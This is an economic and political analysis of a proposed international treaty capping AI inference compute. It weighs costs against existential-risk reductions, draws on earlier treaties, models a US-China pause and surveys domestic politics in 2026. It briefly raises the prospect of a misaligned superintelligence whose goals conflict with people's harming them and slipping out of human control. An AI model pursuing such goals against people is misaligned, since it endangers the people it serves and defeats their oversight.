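| The treaty has a 50% chance of failing and doing no good | 0.25 points if it holds |
| The catastrophe kills a tenth of people | 1.25 points |

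The 50% chance of failure is close to the AI Futures Project's estimate that its own plan has about even odds of breaking down or seriously weakening within ten years.

Whether a cap is worth its cost also depends on the size of the risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. To justify its cost, the cap in the basic example would need to remove one-fortieth of a 5% risk or one-eighth of a 1% risk. If the risk were below 0.125%, even a cap that eliminated it would cost too much.

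The result is most sensitive to the possibility that a cap raises the risk. Suppose a cap has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by half a point and a 40% chance of raising it by half a point, perhaps because an overhang leads to a faster race. The expected reduction is 0.1 points, just short of the basic break-even. Better evidence about how likely a cap is to backfire would therefore be more useful than a more precise estimate of lost GDP.

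### Objections to such sums

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. On this view, the survey medians are opinions, and a calculation based on them only looks precise. But a government that rejects a cap because of its cost is also judging that the danger is small, even if it never states a probability.

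*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work such as Jones's assumes that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, would harm people. It argues that economists should first ask what incentives such a system would have to help or harm people.

The break-even also leaves out lives that AI might save. In earlier work, Jones found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI reduced mortality. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of the world's population. If a cap delayed medical advances that would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, about 0.37% of the population would die as a result over five years, three times the 0.125 points in the basic example. This comparison overstates the loss, since many of those people would be old and have far fewer than 40 years left. It also assumes that the cap would slow medical research,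 though a treaty could exempt such research.

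## When have states accepted costly limits by treaty?

States have mostly accepted limits they expected to gain from. Treaties limiting battleships and ozone-damaging chemicals either saved money or cost very little, and both took effect. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases looked expensive to the United States, which never joined. A much cheaper charge on ships' emissions has stalled since American threats in 2025. A mild inference cap would cost the United States about twice as much as the ozone treaty, while a cap that halved AI use could cost as much as Kyoto or several times more.

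### Battleships, 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were each building battleships largely because the others were. In the Washington Naval Treaty, they agreed with France and Italy to stop building them for ten years, scrap dozens of old and half-built ships, and limit their battleship fleets. The limits were in the ratio of 5 each for the United States and Britain, 3 for Japan, and 1.75 each for France and Italy.

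The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 saved its members money. American naval spending fell from about $650 million in 1921 to about $333 million in 1923, or from roughly 0.9% of national output to 0.4%. Some of that fall would have happened without the treaty, as the navy shrank after the First World War. Japan had even more reason to limit naval spending, because its navy took about a third of the government's budget in 1921.

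The countries that signed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 sacrificed some security. Britain gave up having the largest navy. Japan accepted a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States after both promised not to build new fortifications in places such as Guam and Hong Kong, which made Japan safer close to home. The treaty needed no inspectors because nobody could hide a battleship that took years to build.

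The Washington Naval Treaty's limits on battleships held until the end of 1936, two years after Japan gave notice that it would leave. Meanwhile, the naval rivalry moved to cruisers, because the treaty limited their size but not their number.

Treaty limits on battleships are a better precedent for limiting training than for capping inference. Battleships earned no income, so a navy that stopped building them lost only its position relative to other navies. Some training spending is similar, since developers buy compute partly to keep up with each other. But inference earns money, so under a cap developers would lose income as well as position.

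### The ozone layer, 1987

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that companies once used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. They destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol, richer countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by 1998 and later agreed to stop using them.

Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the costs and benefits the United States expected for itself largely explain why the Montreal Protocol succeeded and the Kyoto Protocol did not. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal treaty would bring the country $3,575 billion in benefits and cost it $21 billion, in 1985 dollars. That cost was about 0.5% of one year's US output, spread over many years. Most of the estimated benefit came from preventing skin cancer, which the agency expected to kill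 more than five million Americans by 2165 if nothing changed.

Even acting alone, the United States would have gained $1,373 billion at the same cost of $21 billion. It still had good reason to want a treaty, because other countries' use was growing. The forecast for 2100 was a 50% loss of ozone with no controls, 49% if only the United States acted, and 1.2% under the treaty.

The cost was low partly because Americans had already given up the easiest uses of CFCs, which the government banned in most spray cans in 1978. DuPont, the world's largest producer, began to support international limits in 1986, after making progress on substitutes. It wanted as many countries as possible to join, so that foreign rivals couldn't keep selling the old chemicals. Britain resisted at first to protect its own producer, Imperial Chemical Industries, which later saw a market for substitutes too.

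Poorer countries had used few CFCs and saw less to gain from limiting them. The Montreal Protocol let them increase their use for ten years before cutting it, and richer countries set up a fund for them that began with $400 million.

Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. The economist Scott Barrett, whose work supplies many of Sunstein's figures, argues that treaties last when their terms make joining and complying each country's own best choice. The trade rules did this because each new member shrank the market open to outsiders, which made staying out more expensive. The treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so no government would be bound alone.

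By 2007, 183 countries had joined and world emissions of these chemicals had fallen by more than 95%.

### Greenhouse gases, 1997

The Kyoto Protocol required industrialized countries to cut their combined greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level by 2008–2012. The American target was a 7% cut. China, India and other developing countries had no limits.

Sunstein takes his main figures from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, who put the cost to the United States at $325 billion in 1990 dollars, or about 5.5% of one year's output. They expected only $12 billion in benefits, because the treaty would have reduced warming by just 0.03°C by 2100. Worldwide, the estimated costs of at least $217 billion also exceeded the benefits of $96 billion.

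The estimated cost was $91 billion if the whole world traded emission permits and $852 billion if no countries did. The cost of an inference cap could have a similarly wide range, because in the earlier example most of the world's permitted chips would sit idle at first if countries divided the cap by population and couldn't trade.

Many of the countries that joined the Kyoto Protocol gave up little. Russia's target was its 1990 level, but its emissions had already fallen 30% below that when its economy collapsed, so it had spare permits to sell. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that such sales would bring Russia and Eastern Europe $112 billion. Germany's emissions had already fallen 10% by 1997, largely because East German industry had shrunk after reunification.

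President Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. In 2003, only three of the 15 European Union members that Sunstein lists were meeting their targets. He expected most to fail, but all 36 countries that took part through 2012 met their targets, nine of them with the help of credits bought from abroad. The world's carbon dioxide emissions still rose by about half between 1990 and 2012, mostly in countries without limits.

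Sunstein says he is describing what American officials believed at the time, not endorsing the figures, and other economists have estimated much larger damage from climate change. Magraw (2008), replying to a shorter version of Sunstein's article, objects that far more activities contribute to climate change than to ozone loss, and that cost-benefit analysis is an unreliable guide. His first point also applies to AI. CFCs had a few uses with good substitutes, but people use AI in almost every kind of office work, so a total cap is more like a limit on energy. A frontier-only cap is closer to the ozone case, because smaller models could be substitutes.

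### Ships' emissions, 2025 to now

In April 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, approved a plan called the Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16. Ships would have to use steadily cleaner fuel or pay for their excess emissions. According to WTOP News' *Nations preserve a plan to adopt a global fee on shipping emissions* (2026), the money would be used to reward low-emission ships and help developing countries replace old ships and dirty fuels.

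Early estimates put the fund's income at roughly $10 billion to $15 billion a year, or about 0.01% of world output. Cleaner fuel would be an additional cost.

In October 2025, delegates voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year, although most people had expected the final vote to be a formality. President Trump had threatened trade measures, and Saudi Arabia and others backed him. National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026) reports that his administration threatened to retaliate against countries that supported the plan. In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to drop it. Schuler's *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* (2026) reports that the State Department called the plan a global carbon tax on shipping and consumers.

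Support recovered a little in the spring, when 59 countries backed the plan and 51 wanted to reopen it, according to Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84*. But talks in November ended without an agreed text, as Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026) reports. On December 4, delegates put off adopting the plan until October 2027.

The shipping plan that survives may be weaker. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) says the closing session approved a text that softens the earlier measures. Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships* says any alternative would still need approval in April before adoption in October. Delegates most likely accepted the weaker text as a basis for more talks, not as a rule.

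Governments still disagree about how to price shipping emissions, who should collect the money and who should receive it, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO emissions deal slips towards 2027 as Cyprus shipowners are left waiting* (2026). Shipowners are not the main obstacle to a deal. Nine international shipping bodies asked governments for a single global rule, partly because owners don't want to order ships without knowing what they will owe.

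### What the successful treaties had in common

| | Did key states expect to gain? | How many had to agree? | Payments to reluctant states | Penalties for staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Yes, they saved money | Five | None, but Japan got a promise on fortifications | None |
| Ozone | Yes, even if the United States acted alone | At first, 11 countries with two-thirds of consumption | A fund and a ten-year delay | Trade restrictions |
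| Kyoto | Not the United States | Dozens, with large emitters exempt | Spare permits for Russia and Eastern Europe | None |
| Shipping | Not the United States or large oil exporters | Two-thirds of the voting parties to the IMO's pollution treaty, or at most about 72 | Planned, but disputed | The United States threatened supporters instead |

Four cases are too few to show which condition matters most, but they suggest that national gain and a small number of essential members matter more than payments or trade penalties. Payments did not bring the United States into Kyoto, and the battleship treaty worked without trade penalties. Payments and penalties help to bring in the remaining states.

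### Would an inference cap pay for itself?

The table compares the expected cost to the United States of the two environmental treaties with that of a five-year cap. The cap's costs are simple five-year totals based on the earlier estimates of lost output, while the treaty costs are discounted sums over much longer periods, so the comparison is rough.

| | Cost, as a share of one year's output | Expected benefit |
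|---|---|---|
| Montreal | 0.5% | $170 per dollar of cost |
| Kyoto | 5.5% (1.5% to 14%, depending on trading) | 4 cents per dollar of cost |
| Cap that cuts AI use by 20%, when AI is 1% of output | 1.0% to 1.2% | Breaks even if the chance of catastrophe falls by about 0.03 points |
| Cap that halves AI use, when AI is 1% of output | 2.5% to 5% | Breaks even at 0.06 to 0.125 points |
| Cap that halves AI use, when AI is 10% of output | 25% to 45% | Breaks even at 0.6 to 1.1 points |

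The break-even figures assume, as before, that an average person has 40 years left, each worth one year's output. They work for a single country because its residents both bear the cost and get the protection. A frontier-only cap would probably cost less than the caps in the table, and a per-system limit of 10^20 FLOP/s might cost almost nothing.

In most of these rows, a cap would be well worth its cost to a government that believed it would cut the risk by one percentage point. If the government expected a cut of only 0.01 points, the return would be closer to Kyoto's. Even the mildest cap would need to cut the risk by four to five points to match Montreal's return, which is nearly all of the 5% risk that is the median estimate in some surveys of AI researchers.

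American officials could estimate skin cancer cases from data on ultraviolet light. There is no comparable evidence about how much a cap would reduce the danger from AI, so officials who dislike the cost can easily choose a low estimate of the reduction. Sunstein also thinks it mattered that people could easily picture skin cancer.

### Who would have to join?

About 85% of the world's AI chips are in the United States and China. That is more than the share of consumption that the Montreal Protocol needed to take effect, and in that respect a cap looks more like the battleship treaty than like Kyoto. The countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, would also have to cooperate.

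More countries would need to join a treaty that aims to prevent misuse. A criminal group needs few chips to run an open-weight model, so a treaty between two countries would not stop it.

An essential country can obstruct a treaty from outside. In the shipping talks, the United States threatened trade penalties, which usually push countries into treaties, to keep others from adopting one. If it opposed an inference cap, it could do the same, and it would still have most of the chips.

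Payments to poorer countries would be small compared with the cost of using less AI. If countries divided 90% of a 20-million-chip cap by present capacity and 10% by population, American companies would need to buy back about 1.4 million permits to keep all their chips running. At the earlier price of $3,000 each, that would cost about $4 billion a year. This is ten times the initial ozone fund but about 1% to 3% of what halving AI use would cost the United States each year if AI were 1% of its economy.

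Penalties for outsiders would be harder to design, because a cap would reward countries that stayed out. In the earlier example of a freeze, the price of AI output rose to between 1.7 and 2.8 times its original level within a year. A data center outside the treaty selling at those prices would earn roughly $15,000 to $25,000 a year from a chip that normally earns $9,000, enough to recover the chip's $30,000 price in one to two years.

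Treaty members could refuse to sell chips to outsiders. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists this among the practical advantages of limiting compute. But a country that already had chips, or could make its own, could still sell AI services to members. Members would have to block those services too, much as members of the Montreal Protocol restricted imports of products that contained CFCs. AI services would be harder to check than refrigerators at a port, because a company's requests to a foreign model are encrypted internet traffic and a reseller can hide where the model runs.

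### A pause that gets harder to keep

Li Gan's model in *Agreements Have a Clock* is the closest published attempt to work out when rivals would keep an AI agreement. It concerns a pause in making AI more capable, not an inference cap. A leading country and a follower six months behind can each pause or secretly continue. Gan chose the numbers below to illustrate the argument, and they are not estimates.

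| What the two countries do | Payoff to each |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| One secretly continues and gets away with it | 3.2 for the cheater, 0.6 for the other |

If one country catches the other cheating in time, it resumes its own program and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. Cheating is therefore a gamble between 3.2 and 1.0, while honest pausing gives a sure 2.5. Pausing is the better choice if the chance of getting caught is at least 32%:

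0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5

Suppose monitoring turns up a hidden program at a rate of m findings per month, and a country has w months to respond. The chance of finding the program in time is 1 − e^(−m × w), which reaches 32% when m × w is 0.383. More monitoring can therefore make up for less time.

Monitoring also costs money. Gan sets the cost at 27 × m for each country, where m is the number of findings a month. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing (2.5 − 1.0), so neither country will pay for more than 0.056 findings a month (1.5 ÷ 27). At that rate, each needs at least 6.9 months to respond (0.383 ÷ 0.056).

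At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader, partly because it can learn less from the leader as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their compute every six months, so a follower that began cheating after one year would catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7. After 18.9 months of pause, the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, and from then on enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth.

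| Version of the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both also do the same amount of safety research, and each can verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

The example ends at month 31.8 because the planned 36-month pause would then finish before a cheater could catch up. This does not mean cooperation fails at that point.

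The main advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer. In Gan's simulation, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. A one-year pause with more safety research reduces it to 29% if only the leader pauses and 27% if both countries do. The leader can't safely pause alone for longer, but a two-year joint pause reduces the chance to 7%. That result assumes the first country to finish developing advanced AI can end the danger from the other's program. Without that assumption, the chance after a two-year joint pause is still 79%.

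Gan's dates also depend on the assumed 40% chance of catastrophe in a race. When Gan uses the higher risks from the simulation, the leader's threat to resume development isn't believable at first because resuming is so dangerous, and cooperation can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Even when cooperation can hold, both countries racing remains a stable outcome, so a good treaty design doesn't guarantee that they will cooperate.

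### The missing cost of lost AI services

Gan assumes that pausing saves money. Racing costs each country 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2, so the 0.6 saved is two-fifths of the total gain from cooperation. The model has no separate cost for the AI services that customers lose.

That may be reasonable for a research pause that leaves customers with their existing models, but not for an inference cap. At unchanged prices, a cap would cost a company such as Anthropic far more in revenue than it saved in serving costs.

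The model can show how much this omission matters. Suppose lost AI services reduce the payoff from cooperation and change nothing else.

| Cost of lost services to each country | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None (Gan's example) | 18.9 |
| 0.1 | about 11.6 |
| 0.2 | under 4 |
| 0.25 | Never |

A cost of 0.25 is less than half of the saving that Gan assumes. These units can't be converted into dollars, because Gan did not base them on any measure of output. The calculation shows only that an agreement barely worth its monitoring costs would stop being worthwhile if it caused much additional loss.

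Limiting the number of chips would help with the other problem, the shrinking catch-up time. In the model, catch-up time shrinks because compute keeps growing. If both countries stopped adding chips, it would stay near 12 months, and cooperation could last as long as the pause. If they could keep buying chips but not use them, the time to respond would still shrink. But a freeze on chips would also hold back AI services, and cooperation would still fail if that loss exceeded about 0.24 for either country.

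## Who would support or block such a treaty at home?

A treaty that capped AI use would need approval from two-thirds of the US Senate, and almost no one in American politics is asking for one. AI companies would have strong reasons to oppose it. Many voters oppose data centers, but no one has asked them to give up AI. China's leaders could ratify a cap easily but would gain little from one that kept China behind. A country that buys most of its AI from abroad, such as Indonesia, might sign in return for a guaranteed supply of AI.

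### Concentrated costs and scattered benefits

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organize better than large groups whose members each have little at stake. In the earlier example, halving its serving would have cost Anthropic $5.4 billion to $7.0 billion in six months, and a company facing that loss will hire lobbyists to oppose the treaty.

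The total benefit of a cap could be much larger. If a cap cut the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by 0.05 percentage points, it would be worth about $5,000 to each American at the $10 million per life that US agencies use. But nobody could tell afterward whether the cap had saved them, and it would protect people whether or not they had lobbied for it.

| Group | What a tight total cap would mean for it | Likely position |
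|---|---|---|
| AI developers and cloud companies | Fewer sales, though perhaps higher prices | Mostly against |
| Chip makers | Few new orders | Strongly against |
| Building trades and utilities | Less construction and lower power sales | Against |
| Shareholders and pension savers | Lower share prices | Against, but poorly organized |
| Firms that rely on AI tools | Higher costs | Against |
| Workers who fear replacement | More time before AI takes over their tasks | Some in favor |
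| Communities that oppose data centers | Fewer new sites, if the cap stops building | In favor of that part |
| Safety groups | Possibly less risk | Divided, since many would rather limit training |

The industry might split over a treaty. If demand is inelastic and governments give permits away for free, companies that already have chips could earn more under a cap than without one. Chip makers would be worse off under almost any design of the cap.

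### How the United States could join

The president can ratify a treaty only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 can block it if all 100 vote. No party has held two-thirds of the seats since the 1960s.

In July 1997, five months before governments agreed on the Kyoto Protocol, the Senate voted 95 to 0 to urge the president not to sign certain kinds of climate agreement. These were agreements that set new limits for rich countries but not for developing ones in the same period, or that would seriously harm the US economy. An inference cap that also bound China would meet the first condition but could easily fail the second, since halving AI use would cost the United States $210 billion to $300 billion a year even if AI were only 1% of its economy. The Senate had approved the much cheaper ozone treaty by 83 to 0 in 1988.

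| Route | Votes needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the Senate | Montreal Protocol |
| Agreement that Congress approves by law | A majority in both chambers, usually with 60 senators to end debate | North American Free Trade Agreement |
| Agreement on the president's own authority | None | Paris climate agreement, which presidents have joined twice and left twice |
| Voluntary pledge by companies | None | White House accord of September 2026 |

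The last two routes avoid the Senate, but a later president or the companies could abandon the deal. A president acting alone would also need legal power to limit what companies do with their own chips. Existing law lets the government restrict chip exports, but it doesn't clearly allow a cap on use at home. Congress would therefore probably still have to pass a law, which 41 senators can usually block.

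Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for a group that opposes strict AI rules, said after the November election that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate", according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

### Campaign money

Hunt's group, Leading the Future, is one of two networks that spent heavily on AI policy in the 2026 elections. Its backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other, Public First, wants stricter rules, and its donors include Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

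| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |

Leading the Future's record looks better than it is, because many of its candidates ran in safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found from federal records that only 5% of the direct spending by AI groups had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Sledge quotes a campaign finance researcher who thinks the companies underestimated how much the public hates the data center buildout.

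The most expensive fight was a New York primary in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law. Public First spent $15 million to support him, but he lost. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman then faced protests from OpenAI employees and dropped a planned second donation of $25 million.

Neither network's spending is a good measure of support for a cap. NDTV Profit describes both as promoters of AI that disagree about regulation, so Public First might well join the opposition to an inference limit. Together they spent about as much as Anthropic earned every 15 hours in the third quarter, and companies facing a binding cap could afford to spend many times more.

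### What voters rejected in November

Democrats won control of Congress, and voters restricted data centers almost everywhere the question was on the ballot. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) counts 40 successes out of 41 local measures. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* cites a count of 44 out of 47, with two undecided.

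Ohio had the most measures, with 21. Before the vote, it already had 125 local moratoriums on data centers (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*). Voters in the city of Piqua banned data centers by two to one and removed three city commissioners who had approved one for Meta. Campaigners want a statewide vote in 2027 on banning any data center that draws more than 25 megawatts. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to power, the ban would limit each site to roughly 25,000 H100-equivalents.

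The industry's economic case did not persuade these voters. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce says data centers supported 69,600 jobs in the state in 2025, including construction jobs (WOWO, *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures*). WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that most projects that already have permits will go ahead.

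Olson's argument helps explain why these campaigns succeeded when a treaty campaign might not. A town that blocks a data center avoids the noise and the strain on its water and power supply, while users everywhere share the loss of having slightly less AI. An inference cap would instead spread its benefits widely and concentrate its losses.

### What the polls asked

In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Most Republicans also opposed having a new data center in their area, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

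| Poll | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules? | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | Will AI harm society more than it helps? | About two-thirds said yes |
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | Would you oppose a new data center in your community? | 76% said yes |
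| Survey of 1,000 US adults, August 2026 | Do you oppose data centers in your community? | 65% said yes, including 52% of Republicans |
| Bowling Green State University, October 2026 | Do you favor a temporary ban on building data centers? (Ohio only) | 71% said yes |

The questions are paraphrased. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, Newsweek, 2026) reports the Ohio poll, and the August survey comes from researchers writing in Talking Points Memo.

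None of these polls asked people whether they would pay more for AI or use less of it. About 115 million Americans use AI, most of them for free. When the August survey asked people why they opposed data centers, 28% cited environmental damage, the most common reason, and 13% expressed broad distrust of AI and the industry. A majority that favors fewer data centers may therefore include many people who would strongly object to losing their chatbot.

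State limits on data centers could still make a treaty more likely. President Trump said in November that he would not let American companies build data centers abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he enforced that ban while more states blocked new sites, American capacity would grow more slowly without any limit on China. The United States would then give up much less than it would now by signing a treaty that also slowed China.

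### Where company and government leaders stand

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, and Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down. But the practical commitments are much smaller. According to thezvi, the only step Anthropic would take on its own is to accept outside evaluators. The company's filing also ties its business to continued progress.

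Anthropic's shareholders could not force it to oppose a treaty. Its founders jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so the company could follow their views even if doing so lowered its share price. Most AI companies don't have this arrangement.

Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Such a pause would limit new models but might leave existing ones in use.

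President Trump rejected slowing down AI in September and signed a voluntary accord with AI companies. In November he still opposed "any form of globalist regulation". But after meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he said AI might be "too super" and, without giving details, that the two countries would set "joint guardrails". KJZZ notes that he was under pressure over growing technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House cyber director.

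### The US-China dialogue

The U.S. and China agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI, which would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*).

None of the aims that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described for the dialogue before the Shenzhen meeting would limit compute. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists them as avoiding misunderstandings, sharing good ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and warning each other of serious incidents.

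Bessent said afterward that the presidents had agreed to always involve people in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The two presidents planned to meet again in mid-December in Miami.

Bessent also said that American labs must keep their lead because it is the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argues instead that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects an American slowdown to slow China too, since Chinese progress largely builds on American progress. If he is wrong, the United States would lose part of its lead by acting first, and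 senators would probably not take that risk.

### China

China's national legislature ratifies treaties through its Standing Committee, which doesn't vote against the Communist Party's leaders. A cap would therefore depend on whether those leaders wanted it. Companies such as Huawei, ByteDance and Alibaba would have reasons to object, but could object only in private.

Xi's public position is closer to supporting a safety agreement than a cap. The state news agency Xinhua reported that he told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Chinese public opinion is also unusually favorable to AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos surveys people online, so its Chinese sample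 is more urban and better educated than the population as a whole.

China currently wants relief from American chip controls. Days before the summit, Washington tightened them to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero saying that China "needs to stop this spiral".

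An offer from Washington of more access to chips would be worth little under a cap, because China could run the extra chips only if its allowance were larger. Bessent also says China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it is building its own industry. A larger allowance would probably appeal to Beijing more than chip sales but be harder for an American president to defend.

### Indonesia

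Indonesia's parliament has to approve treaties that widely affect people's lives, and the governing coalition has a large majority there. The country has few AI chips to shut down. In the Ipsos survey, 80% of Indonesians saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI, so voters would probably resist higher prices more than the loss of data centers.

If countries divided a cap of 20 million H100e equally per person, Indonesia's 285 million people would get permits for about 690,000. Selling nearly all of them at $3,000 each would bring in about $2 billion a year. If AI grew to 1% of Indonesia's $1.4 trillion economy, a cap that halved the country's AI use would cost $10 billion to $14 billion a year. Permit sales would cover that loss only while Indonesia used little AI, or if permits became much more expensive.

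A guaranteed supply of chips might matter more to Indonesia. Washington's November rule requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia and four other countries but exempts American companies, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Indonesia's access already depends on Washington's decisions, so a treaty that protected that access would give the country a guarantee it doesn't have now.

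### What could change the balance

The same scarcity rent can't go to both companies and voters. If the United States gave away permits for 15 million H100e, each worth $3,000 a year, chip owners would receive $45 billion a year and might stop fighting the cap. If it auctioned the permits and shared the money equally among residents, each would get about $130 a year. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982, and politicians there find it very hard to cut. Plan A includes a similar dividend, funded by selling rights to use compute.

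Direct payments to owners of stranded chips look harder to pass than free permits. In October, House progressives introduced a resolution against bailing out AI companies if the boom collapses, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

A cap could also protect customers. Kokotajlo suggests requiring developers to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research. Anthropic used at most 34% for serving in early 2026, so the rule would more than double the compute it uses to serve customers and sharply cut its research. Users would have reason to support this rule, though it is nearly the opposite of a cap on inference compute.

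Kokotajlo estimates that equipment to verify a US-China deal would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center, so verification is unlikely to be the main source of opposition at home. He and his coauthors still put the chance of something like Plan A at only 5% to 20%. Semafor suggests that a message about prosperity might win more support than fear has, since Plan A would allow very fast growth.

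Visible harm could shift opinion faster than better messaging. Scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, two years before governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. AI has had no comparable discovery, although Trump's change of tone came after a series of outages.
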